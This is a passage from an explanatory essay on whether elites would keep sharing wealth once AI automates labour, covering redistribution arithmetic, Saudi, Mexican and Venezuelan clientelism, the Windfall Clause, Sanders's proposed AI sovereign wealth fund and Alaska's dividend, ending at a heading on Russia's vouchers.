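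Saint-Paul finds that if a single owner sets policy, the tax will be just high enough for people to afford that owner's product. But if owners compete by lobbying, producers of necessities outbid the others and prevent any redistribution. The argument also fails if wages fall to zero, because in the same calculation sales, profits and tax revenue then fall to zero too, whatever the tax rate. Owners as a group can't get richer by giving people money to spend on the owners' products. They could instead use their machines to make things for themselves and each other.

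A ruler with an automated army would still need chips and spare parts. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell to someone who had seized power, although chips already installed would keep working for years. Carvalho notes that AI companies could put similar pressure on countries by cutting off access to their systems, much as striking workers withhold their labor. A foreign government or company might use this pressure to defend democracy abroad, but it would be acting in its own interests. Such pressure would also offer little protection to citizens of the countries that control the chips and the leading AI systems.

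Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Judges may keep ruling against the government, and officials may keep obeying the courts, long after a ruler no longer needs either. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but think material incentives usually outweigh them in the long run. Their main historical support comes from Ian Morris, a historian who argues that farming pushed societies towards hierarchy and that industry later rewarded more freedom. Those changes took generations, so a democracy might survive for decades on habit alone, unless someone deliberately used AI to end it.

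### How far automation has gone

As of late 2026, rulers still need people for nearly everything. AI systems can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, although people still direct and check much of the work. Most physical jobs still need people. Armies need people to build, supply and command the drones that have changed warfare, and no government could police a country with machines alone. Rich countries still get most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend.

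If office work continues to be easier to automate than physical work, people will lose their forms of leverage at different times. Office workers' strikes and taxes would matter less while governments still relied on human soldiers and police. Those soldiers and police would have parents and friends who had lost their jobs, so letting these people fall into poverty would be a serious risk for a government. It would therefore have a strong reason to share AI wealth, but only until machines could replace the soldiers and police too.

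## If AI makes comfort cheap, will those in power keep paying for it?

Rulers who needed nothing from most people might go on supporting them if AI made society vastly richer, because a tiny share of elite wealth could then keep everyone comfortable. People who already had plenty would also have little reason to risk it in a coup.

### How rich would the elite have to be?

Rudolf Laine, Luke Drago's co-author, has quantified the first half of this argument. He calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, growing about 70,000-fold, before giving away 1 percent of it could provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000.

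The arithmetic is sound. Giving half a million dollars to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $4,100 trillion. If American billionaires start with about $6 trillion, 1 percent of their wealth is $60 billion, and the gift would cost about 68,000 times that. Sixteen doublings would multiply their wealth by 65,536, so 1 percent of it would then almost cover the gift.

If wealth grew by 3 percent a year, this would take nearly 380 years. At 30 percent a year it would take about 42 years, and if wealth doubled every six months, only 8.

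More modest support would become affordable much sooner. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, and paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost slightly more than that. If output grew 100-fold, the same payment would take about 1 percent of it.

These figures assume that a dollar still buys as much food and housing as it does now. AI companies would compete with everyone else for land and electricity and could push up the price of both. Output might then grow much faster than the number of people who could live comfortably on 1 percent of it.

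Most of the rich wouldn't have to be generous for the poor to live well. It could be enough for one billionaire in a hundred to give everything, or for one in ten to give a tenth. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, allows that a little redistribution and some private charity might let even the poor live like kings. But donors can help only the people they can reach. If a less generous ruler controlled a country's borders and food supply, even a very rich donor elsewhere might be unable to do much for the people there.

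### Would comfortable people still want power?

William MacAskill's case for sharing assumed that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. The case gets stronger if, beyond some point, extra wealth stops mattering at all. Alexander points out that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires, which works out to more than 130 million stars each. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by fighting for more.

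Some wants have no obvious limit, though. Alexander suggests that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let rich people have thousands or millions of children. Someone who wanted to spread a religion across the galaxy could also use almost any amount of wealth.

Status stays scarce however rich a society becomes, because only one person can be the richest or the most powerful. Alexander expects the last scarce goods to be mostly prestige items, such as old works of art and land on Earth, and sees little harm in some people owning more of them than others. That seems right about paintings, but political office is different because whoever holds it can give orders to everyone else.

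A rough calculation shows how a taste for control could make a rich person more willing to attempt a coup. Suppose their comfort scores 99 out of 100. Ruling the country would raise the score to 100, and a failed coup would cut it to 30. If they cared only about comfort, they would need a 99 percent chance of success before trying. If ruling were worth another 20 points for its own sake, a 77 percent chance would be enough.

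If society were so rich that even failed plotters lived well, with a score of 90, the person who enjoys ruling would need only a 30 percent chance of success. Abundance discourages people who want comfort from plotting, but it can embolden people who want control, because they have less to lose if they fail.

### Factions that fear each other

People who are content with what they have may still seize power to protect it. Suppose two groups each control an automated army, and each values peace at 100 and being conquered at 0. A group that strikes first is sure to win, but the damage reduces the value of winning to 90. It therefore does better to strike if it thinks the other side is more than 10 percent likely to attack.

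Making both groups richer doesn't change that threshold if it raises the value of peace and of victory by the same proportion. The threshold depends on how reliably a surprise attack works. If an attack succeeded only half the time, and failure was as bad as being conquered, the threshold would rise to 55 percent. AI might make surprise attacks more reliable, and a faction with automated forces would no longer have to worry about a popular revolt or about workers sabotaging its supplies.

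Wealth can even make its owner a target. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state would seize. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, who took no part in politics but found his name on a list. He cried that his country estate was prosecuting him, and someone killed him soon afterwards. Rich people who know this can happen may not feel safe staying out of politics.

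Alexander is more hopeful about a world with several strong groups. If no coalition can assemble more than half of all power, nobody can overthrow the government, and democratic rules continue much as they do now. Voters might then tax the rich more heavily, because economic growth would no longer depend on entrepreneurs. Alexander thinks this outcome is fairly likely, but it depends on power adding up the way votes do. If surprise counts for a lot, a group with 30 percent of all power might defeat the others one at a time.

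A single ruler who had nothing to fear might behave better than rival factions. Much of the cruelty in history had practical motives. Leopold II's agents terrorized people in the Congo to make them collect rubber, and Russian landowners extracted income from their serfs. A ruler served by machines would not need forced labor, and most people have at least some goodwill towards others when it requires no sacrifice.

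But this removes only some of the reasons to treat people badly. People would still occupy land that the ruler might want for something else. A struggle for absolute power also favours ruthless competitors, and if the winner turned out to be cruel or indifferent, nobody could correct the mistake.

### What it costs to stop

Those in power have little to gain by ending a cheap payment, but ending it may not hurt them either. The payment may last for years because nobody bothers to cancel it, and then stop when someone finds another use for the money.

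Support can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. In 1996 the United States replaced its main cash welfare programme for poor families with grants to the states of about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has barely changed the amount since, while prices have roughly doubled, so the grants now buy about half as much. They have also fallen from about 0.2 percent of national income to about 0.05 percent. Keeping them in line with prices would have cost only about another 0.05 percent of national income.

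The country expanded other help for poor people, including tax credits and health insurance, but Congress let this payment shrink even as it became easier to afford.

People could protect themselves by saving while the payments lasted. Alexander imagines an economy in which investments grow 1,000-fold in a year and everyone receives $50,000. Someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later and could live without further payments. Returns that high are speculative, and the savings would be safe only if courts still protected ordinary investors. People who expected the payments to continue would also have little reason to save.

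### Saudi Arabia in 2011

Saudi Arabia's rulers paid generously when they felt threatened. By February 2011, uprisings had driven out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and Saudi activists were calling for protests at home. In February and March, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of new spending over several years, roughly a quarter of the previous year's national income. He promised 500,000 homes, bonuses and a higher minimum wage for state employees, and support for the unemployed.

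The king also promised 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police. Protests remained small outside the mainly Shia towns of the Eastern Province, but he had bought goodwill and policing at the same time, so it's unclear which of the two kept protests small.

The government built the homes slowly. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, it also began to take money back from state employees:

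- In September 2016 it suspended many of their bonuses and allowances.
- In April 2017 it restored them. It said that its finances had improved, but activists had also been calling for protests online.
- In 2018 it introduced a 5 percent sales tax and gave state employees an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month to help with rising prices.
- In 2020, when oil prices fell again, it stopped the extra payment and tripled the tax.

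These cuts did not reverse the 2011 promises one by one. The Saudi government also waited to make them until it was short of money, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's simple model the elite stops paying as soon as the threat passes.

That gives optimists some comfort, because a state with vast AI wealth would seldom run short of money. But fear prompted the spending, as it apparently had in Oman. Saudi Arabia had been rich in oil for decades, but the king announced these benefits within weeks after two neighbouring presidents fell from power.

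### Why do rich countries support people who don't work?

Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, think this sort of pessimism may go too far. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), they point out that essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including destitute and disabled people and especially the elderly. They see nothing that would necessarily stop such payments from continuing indefinitely.

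Pensioners are an awkward example because they can vote and do. In 2024 the British government stopped paying about 10 million pensioners a winter fuel allowance worth up to £300 a year. This saved only about 0.05 percent of national income. The governing party then did badly in local elections in May 2025, and in June the government restored the payment to about 9 million people.

The same government announced in February 2025 that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 and spend the money on defence. The aid recipients had no votes in Britain, and the government made no similar retreat that year. Drago and Laine's warning about competition between states fits this case well, since the government moved money from people who could not help it compete to the armed forces.

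One government's choices can't settle the question, and voters may care more about their own country's pensioners than about foreigners. But foreign aid is probably the closer comparison for Laine's calculation, which involves helping everyone on Earth. In 2024, rich countries' governments gave about a third of 1 percent of national income in aid. Although its aid had been cheap, the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

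Votes don't fully explain why governments support people, since dictatorships pay pensions too. In 2018 the Russian government planned to raise women's retirement age from 55 to 63, but after protests President Vladimir Putin reduced the proposed age to 60. Disabled and destitute people receive support in many democracies even though they are too few to decide most elections.

Working people vote for pensions and disability benefits partly to insure themselves. They expect to grow old, they know they could become disabled or lose their jobs, and they have parents they would otherwise have to support. The owners of an automated economy would have much less reason to want this insurance, because few of them would ever expect to live on the basic payment. Today's transfers show that societies can support people who don't work, but they are weaker evidence of what an elite would do if it no longer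 shared those people's risks.

### Could the rich hold one another to it?

Payments might also last without any pressure from the people who receive them. Trammell and Ho note that when one rich person cheats on taxes today, the others in effect act together against the cheat, because their taxes fund law enforcement. Each keeps paying because the others would act the same way against anyone else who stopped.

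They imagine robot owners sustaining charity in a similar way, through what they call a philanthropic equilibrium. Each owner values the others' cooperation, and the others cooperate only with owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population.

Suppose ten owners each have an income of 1,000 and give away 10, and each gains 200 from trading with the others. If one owner stopped giving and the others refused to trade with him, he would save 10 but lose 200, so nobody would stop alone. But if all ten agreed to stop together, each would save 10 and lose nothing. The recipients would have no bargaining power, because they have nothing the owners want.

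The owners might not think a saving of 1 percent was worth the trouble of a new agreement. The danger would come if they had another reason to reopen the existing one, such as a war that made them want every resource for defence, or a new generation of owners who had never promised anything. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end the arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. They understand why people might want a firmer guarantee, such as wider ownership of the machines.

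OpenAI has already renegotiated one arrangement for sharing AI wealth. It originally limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander thought the nonprofit might plausibly have paid this money out as a universal basic income, although its plans were never clear. The limit cost investors nothing at first, because profits on that scale were remote. As the company's prospects improved, investors pressed OpenAI to remove the limit, and it did so in October 2025.

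The nonprofit instead received about 26 percent of OpenAI's shares. The company had also planned to end the nonprofit's control over it, but dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change in court.

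## Who gains power when people live on AI payments?

If a government or company can cut off one person's payments while it goes on paying everyone else, each recipient has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This can give the payer power over recipients even if it never stops a payment.

Clientelism is giving people benefits in return for political support, with a threat to withdraw them. The payer must know who the recipients are, see or guess their politics, and be able to exclude some of them. A mayor can't easily stop opponents from using a paved road, but can leave them off the list for a monthly food parcel.

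Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni, in *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*, distinguish discretionary programmes, in which officials choose the recipients, from those in which a formula determines eligibility. Both can pay cash to individuals, but if the law gives a pension to everyone over 65, an official cannot lawfully take it away from someone who votes for the opposition.

The payer's leverage also depends on what else people have to live on. Suppose someone has $40,000 a year, including a government payment of $10,000, and believes that joining an opposition party carries a 10 percent chance of losing the payment. If each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, that risk is as bad as losing about $1,100 a year for certain. If the payment makes up $36,000 of the $40,000, the same risk is as bad as losing about $8,200 a year for certain.

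### How Mexico's ruling party stayed in power

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico for seven decades, until 2000, and held regular elections throughout. Local governments got about 80 percent of their money from higher levels of government, which the party controlled. Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2003), in *Tragic Brilliance*, model how this dependence kept the PRI in office. A town that elected the opposition would lose funds, but one town's vote couldn't change the national government. So even if most people in every town preferred the opposition, voters in each town did best to support the PRI unless they expected most other towns to switch too.

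The party's hold weakened when some towns found other sources of income. According to a Hoover Institution article, the towns that switched to the main right-wing opposition party were richer, grew faster and traded more with other countries. Economic crisis had also left the PRI with less to hand out. Once a few towns had switched, others could follow more safely. The opposition won about 8 percent of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly 50 percent in 1997.

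The PRI's best-known discretionary programme was Pronasol, which spent an average of 1.18 percent of national income a year on projects that communities and local governments proposed. Magaloni (2006), in *The Politics of Vote Buying*, used the first database to cover this spending in all of Mexico's more than 2,400 municipalities. Magaloni later found, with Diaz-Cayeros and Estévez, that Pronasol's benefits for individuals were about 50 percent more likely to go to districts the PRI controlled than to contested ones, and about twice as likely to go to PRI districts as to opposition ones. Some of this gap may be because loyal communities were keener to apply.

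In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an elite pays people because it fears a revolt. Albertus, Fenner and Slater argue that authoritarian rulers often distribute benefits on their own initiative to strengthen their hold on power, which they call coercive distribution. It weakens rival elites and makes ordinary people dependent on the state. The Shah of Iran's land reform seems to be an example. A president who seized the AI companies and paid everyone a dividend from their profits would be another. The payments might be generous, but the president would have removed the country's richest potential opponents and gained power over everyone else.

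### Venezuela's food boxes

In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government sent its offices a list of several million people who had petitioned to remove him. Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the list to household surveys and found that people identified as opponents lost 5 percent of their earnings and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, could pressure people more directly. In 2016, as oil revenue fell, his government began selling subsidised food boxes through local committees called CLAPs. Pro-government organisations appoint most of each committee's members, and a neighbour typically delivers boxes to no more than 15 families. These neighbours can learn who attends rallies, though they can't see how anyone votes.

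The government also pays benefits through the Patria System, a digital platform linked to an identity card. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that the platform collects data on people's banking transactions and their relationships with relatives, neighbours and friends. In 2025, about 82 percent of households received food boxes.

During regional elections in October 2017, Venezuela's government set up booths beside polling stations where people could renew their cards. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) describes how staff could see late in the day who had not renewed and urge them to come, and so to vote. Penfold thinks this helped the government win 18 of 23 states. But some accounts of pressure at the booths are anecdotal, and Penfold doesn't rule out ballot stuffing.

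It is hard to tell from surveys whether officials favoured their supporters. CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* reports a survey in which 83 percent of Maduro's voters said the boxes were their main source of food, compared with 14 percent of independents. But *How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez 2024) points out that a government's supporters may be more willing to join its programmes, which would produce such a gap even if officials offered boxes to everyone.

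Rodríguez avoided this problem by studying an unexpected election. In November 2021, an opposition candidate was ahead in the race for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state, when the Supreme Court annulled the vote and ordered another for January. The neighbouring state of Apure had no repeat election. Rodríguez used a survey of 2,500 households to compare the two states.

Before the repeat election, the odds that a household in Barinas received at least one box were 3.9 times higher relative to Apure, after adjusting for differences between households and general changes over time. December's boxes also tended to arrive early. The result is tentative because the share of households receiving boxes rose by fewer percentage points in Barinas than in Apure, and the effect on the number of boxes was only borderline significant.

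People who had voted for third parties in November received the most boxes, about 26 percent more than people who had voted for the government. This suggests that officials were trying to win over undecided voters more than to reward loyal ones. The opposition still won by 14 points.

In July 2024, when more than 8 million households were receiving food boxes, tally sheets that the opposition collected showed that it had also won the presidential election easily. Many people had evidently taken the food and voted against the government. Control over food had not won Maduro enough votes, so he relied on the electoral council, which declared him the winner anyway, and on the security forces, which suppressed the protests.

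The payment system stayed in use after American forces removed Maduro in January 2026. In June, the acting president used it to pay a special subsidy to people in La Guaira, according to *Gobierno activa subsidio especial para guaireños por Sistema Patria* (Flores, 2026). In October, she told a United Nations food forum that food should never become an instrument of political pressure. *Delcy pidió en Roma lo que el chavismo negó con los CLAP* (Prado, 2026) contrasts her statement with years of evidence that officials had used food boxes to apply such pressure.

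### Payments that follow rules

Mexico replaced much of its discretionary spending in the late 1990s. Progresa, which began in 1997, paid poor mothers an average of about $35 a month if their children attended school and the family went to medical check-ups. De La O, in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, describes how its designers tried to keep politicians out of it:

- The federal budget set out the formula for choosing recipients.
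- A new agency paid families directly, bypassing state governors.
- Everything sent to families stated that payments did not depend on how they voted.
- The programme started a month after the 1997 elections, and later budgets banned any expansion in the six months before an election.

Recipients seem to have believed these assurances. In 2009, Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni interviewed families in 48 poor communities in the state of Oaxaca, and all of them said their benefits were secure. One mother recalled that before, "you had to be with the PRI to get anything from the government."

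A programme like this may still win votes for the government that runs it. Officials had randomly chosen some villages to join Progresa earlier than others, so De La O could compare how the two groups voted in the 2000 presidential election. In the villages that joined early, turnout was 7 percent higher and the PRI's vote share was 9 percent higher, while support for other parties was unchanged. De La O concluded that the programme had brought more PRI supporters to the polls rather than frightened opponents into changing sides.

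That result has not held up well. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) analysed two large experiments in Mexico and found no effect on turnout or support for the incumbent. *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending and voting preferences in rural Mexico* (Niño-Zarazúa, Filipovich and Santillán, 2018) reports that De La O's effect disappeared once Imai and colleagues corrected errors in the data. Comparing villages that joined early with those that joined late could miss a real effect, though, if people in both were equally grateful.

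Evidence from other countries is more favourable to incumbents. A review by Araújo, cited in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, finds that such programmes generally win votes for incumbents. The political scientist Zucco used a 2006 survey to study Bolsa Família, a similar programme in Brazil. According to De La O's summary, receiving the payments raised the probability of voting for the incumbent by 30 and 43 percent in the two lowest income groups. People may exaggerate such support when an interviewer asks, but a study of Uruguay, also cited by De La O, found that recipients still favoured the government after their payments had ended. Since the payments had already stopped, fear of losing them probably doesn't explain this support.

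Winning votes by helping people is a normal part of democracy. But a leader who introduced a large AI dividend might become popular enough to weaken courts and elections with little resistance, even without threatening to take the money away.

Rules about who gets paid also don't stop a government from changing the amount. In July 2022, Brazil's Congress amended the constitution to raise the payment that had replaced Bolsa Família from 400 to 600 reais a month until December. President Jair Bolsonaro was seeking re-election that October and narrowly lost.

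### What AI would change

No country yet pays people an AI dividend they could live on, and Alaska's yearly payment from its oil fund is far smaller than a wage. The dangers below are therefore mostly forecasts, although parts of them have already happened in Venezuela.

If payments replaced wages, people would have much more to lose by offending whoever pays them. They would also lack the outside income that helped Mexican towns break with the PRI. Anyone cut off for supporting the opposition would have no wages to live on and would need savings, or help from friends who probably depend on the same payer.

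Selective punishment would also need fewer people. If each neighbour who delivers food boxes in Venezuela serves 15 families, it takes about 500,000 neighbours to reach the 7.6 million households that got boxes in 2025. These neighbours may feel sorry for a hungry family or keep quiet about what they know. With digital payments, a handful of officials could cut off anyone in the country. Venezuela already has the payment platform and the personal data, but AI that guesses each recipient's politics and stops payments automatically is still a forecast.

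Such guesses could deter opposition without being very accurate. Suppose 100,000 of 1 million recipients are active opponents, and an AI system judges each person correctly 90 percent of the time. It would flag 90,000 opponents, but also 90,000 of the other 900,000 people. If the government cut off everyone flagged, half of them would not have been active opponents, and losing the money might turn them against the government. But an opponent would face a 90 percent chance of losing the payments, compared with 10 percent for everyone else, so people would have a strong reason to avoid even looking like opponents.

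Paying everyone wouldn't solve this. A government that cancels a payment to millions of people can expect a backlash like the one from British pensioners, but if it quietly suspends payments to one person in a thousand, most people lose nothing and may never hear about it.

The payer might also be a company. No company now supports a whole population, but employers have used workers' dependence against them before. In September 1913, coal companies in southern Colorado evicted striking miners and their families from company-owned houses. An AI company that provided most people's income could similarly stop paying anyone who campaigned to regulate it. A government could forbid this if it didn't also depend on the company.

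Moving payments from the state to companies wouldn't necessarily make people freer. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, says that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening up their economies, and argues that dictators cracked down on outsiders to reassure party officials and officers who feared losing influence. He also suggests that China's AI industry may be creating a new elite whose success depends on its relationship with Xi Jinping. A company that depended on its government in this way would be unlikely to keep paying people the government wanted to punish.

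### Who would enforce the rules against the payer?

An automatic entitlement would pay every adult without an application or regular renewal, so officials would have fewer chances to pressure recipients. They could still suspend someone's payments on suspicion of fraud. In Mexico, the ruling PRI lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997, so it could no longer set the budget and rules of the cash-transfer program Progresa alone. Legislators could likewise enforce an AI dividend as long as they controlled the budget. Staff could also refuse an illegal order to stop someone's payments, unless AI systems had replaced them.

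Several independent payers would reduce the damage any one of them could do. In the earlier example, suppose three payers each provided $12,000 of the $36,000, and only one objected to the recipient's politics. A 10 percent chance of losing that payer's money would be as bad as a certain loss of about $1,400, compared with $8,200 with a single payer. Competition authorities could stop the payers from merging or acting together, but they could do much less to stop a government from giving every payer the same order.

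Even a healthy democracy can give such an order. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers against protesters who were blockading central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. They unfroze most of the accounts within days, but a federal judge did not rule until January 2024 that the government had been unjustified in using those powers.

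Courts protect recipients better if they have to rule before the money stops. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that officials must give people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. A similar rule for AI dividends would keep payments going while recipients argued their case. It would work only if judges were independent and the people or machines running the payment system carried out their rulings. In Venezuela, a recipient who had lost food boxes for supporting the opposition would have had to appeal to the courts that annulled the opposition's victory in Barinas.

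Giving people assets instead of payments can weaken a ruling party's hold, if someone outside the party protects their ownership. Many Mexican farmers had long used communal land without secure title, so local politicians could threaten to give it to someone else. Between 1993 and 2007, a national programme gave them certificates that a third party could enforce, without changing who was entitled to use the land. *Vote Suppression and Insecure Property Rights* (Castañeda Dower and Pfutze, 2012), a preliminary draft covering more than 10,000 municipal elections, found that the certificates cut the long-ruling PRI's chance of winning by up to 15 percent. More opposition supporters turned out, apparently because they no longer feared for their land, while the PRI's own vote didn't fall.

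The PRI was in power when this programme began. A ruling party may accept such a reform because voters may reward the politicians who introduce it. In *Breaking Clientelism or Rewarding Incumbents?*, Larreguy, Marshall and Trucco make this point about a similar programme in Mexican cities. But shares in an AI company would be easier to take than a farm. To take a farm, an official would have to send someone to remove the family, whereas whoever kept the electronic register of shareholders could freeze a million people's shares at once.

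## Can public ownership of AI make sharing hard to reverse?

How easily a ruler could take people's shares depends on whose name the shares are in, who votes them and where the company operates. Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. Charity gives the least control, followed in increasing order by a universal basic income (UBI), a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and universal basic capital (UBC), in which people hold shares of their own. A form of UBC in which people can also switch off the machines they own gives the most.

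| Scheme | Who owns the capital | Who votes the shares | What it would take to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | The same owners | The donors change their minds |
| UBI | Private shareholders | The same shareholders | A smaller budget or a new law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Officials | A decision to spend the money on something else |
| UBC | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Taking or cancelling millions of people's shares |
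| UBC with switches | Each citizen | Each citizen | Taking the shares and disabling the switches |

Wherever shares fall in this ranking, they have an advantage over taxes when a company moves, because a shareholder is still entitled to dividends, while a government can tax only business done within its reach.

A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might hand out shares instead: people may save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply, and wide ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few. The third matters most here. Someone who sells a share keeps all the money, while everyone else bears some of the danger of more concentrated ownership, so people may sell more readily than is good for the country.

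### From a company's promise to a public stake

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of the present proposals, proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed 0.1 percent of world output, about $120 billion today. It would then give away 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of any between 1 and 10 percent of world output, and half of anything above that.

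In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion a year. But if a company in 2019 had only a 1 percent chance of such success and discounted future money at 10 percent a year, the promise would have cost it the equivalent of $649 million. It is easy to get a company to make such a cheap promise early, but the company will be tempted to escape it once it owes billions. OpenAI's investors, for example, had its profit limit removed. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably couldn't stop a company determined to break it. The company would also keep all its shares and votes.

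A public fund would own part of the companies instead. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. In June, President Donald Trump said a government stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares and Anthropic would not take part.

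By July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company give up 5 percent of its equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). But no legal mechanism existed for such a scheme (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but sixteen months later the fund still did not exist.

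The terms of a stake can matter more than its size. In August 2025 the U.S. government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets Trump personally veto decisions such as moving production abroad. So a 5 percent stake in an AI company could bring little more than dividends, or it could give a president considerable control.

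*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit in return for public ownership. A government that lost money whenever it regulated a company might well regulate it less.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger public stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue as many new shares in every class as it already had and give them to a fund in the Treasury. The fund would then hold 50 percent of the votes, and a founder who had controlled 82 percent would be left with 41 percent. Companies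 with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part.

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund's value each year would give everyone just over $1,000. Paying everyone $40,000 at the same rate would require a fund about 39 times as large.

Citizens would not own any of these shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose company directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would have to publish how they voted.

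A determined ruling party could get around some of these safeguards. One party often holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, so it could write the lists as well as choose from them. The protection against dismissal may also fail. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump remove commission members who had similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

The payments would be less secure than the shares. Sanders's office says the law would guarantee that AI's benefits go to everyone, but the Senate bill authorizes but does not require Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund each year on direct payments or things like health care and housing. Congress could pay people nothing in a given year without selling a share or repealing the law.

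The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee without a cosponsor, and BillTrack50 listed no further action by August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

The British Labour MP Liam Byrne argued in his book *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024) for a national wealth fund that would help give people capital of their own. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so if a British fund bought their shares, its dividends would depend on the US government allowing the companies to pay them.

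### A share for every child

The United States has already begun something like UBC on a small scale. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which hold investments in children's names. In November 2026 SpaceX (2026), which had taken over Elon Musk's xAI that February, promised one share to every active account, and Musk promised to match it. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) values the two shares at about $255 per child. *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an Anthropic founder also plans a large gift to the accounts.

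The SpaceX gift would spread wealth much more than power. If all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualified, the children would together own about 1 percent of SpaceX but have 0.2 percent of the votes, because their shares carry one vote each and another class of shares carries ten each. Musk would still control more than 80 percent of the votes.

Once a share is in a child's account, Musk can't cancel the gift by changing his mind. Under temporary Treasury rules, families can't sell it for up to five years. But the additional share Musk says he will give every child each year is still only a promise, and Lin notes that neither Musk nor the company has explained how.

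Britain once ran a similar scheme, and existing accounts survived when the government stopped opening new ones. From 2005 the government opened a Child Trust Fund for every child born since September 2002, usually with £250 or more. A new government decided in 2010 to end the scheme, so children born after 2 January 2011 got nothing. About six million children kept the accounts they already had.

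### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the payments to residents. A 1976 amendment set aside part of the state's oil revenue and barred politicians from spending the principal. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and for decades it calculated the amount using a formula in ordinary law.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, leaving Alaska short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor could set the dividend each year like any other spending.

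The payment has since risen and fallen with the state budget. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a separate payment for energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The old formula is still in the law and would have paid more than three times as much in 2025. The fund has kept growing, and a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts it at over $89 billion.

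In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. He never managed to, because many legislators wanted the money for schools and other services. Alaska remained a normal democracy, and its government had a reasonable case for spending the money differently. Even so, Alaskans received smaller payments while the fund they owned grew. Sanders's fund would also let Congress decide how much to pay out.

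### Russia's vouchers

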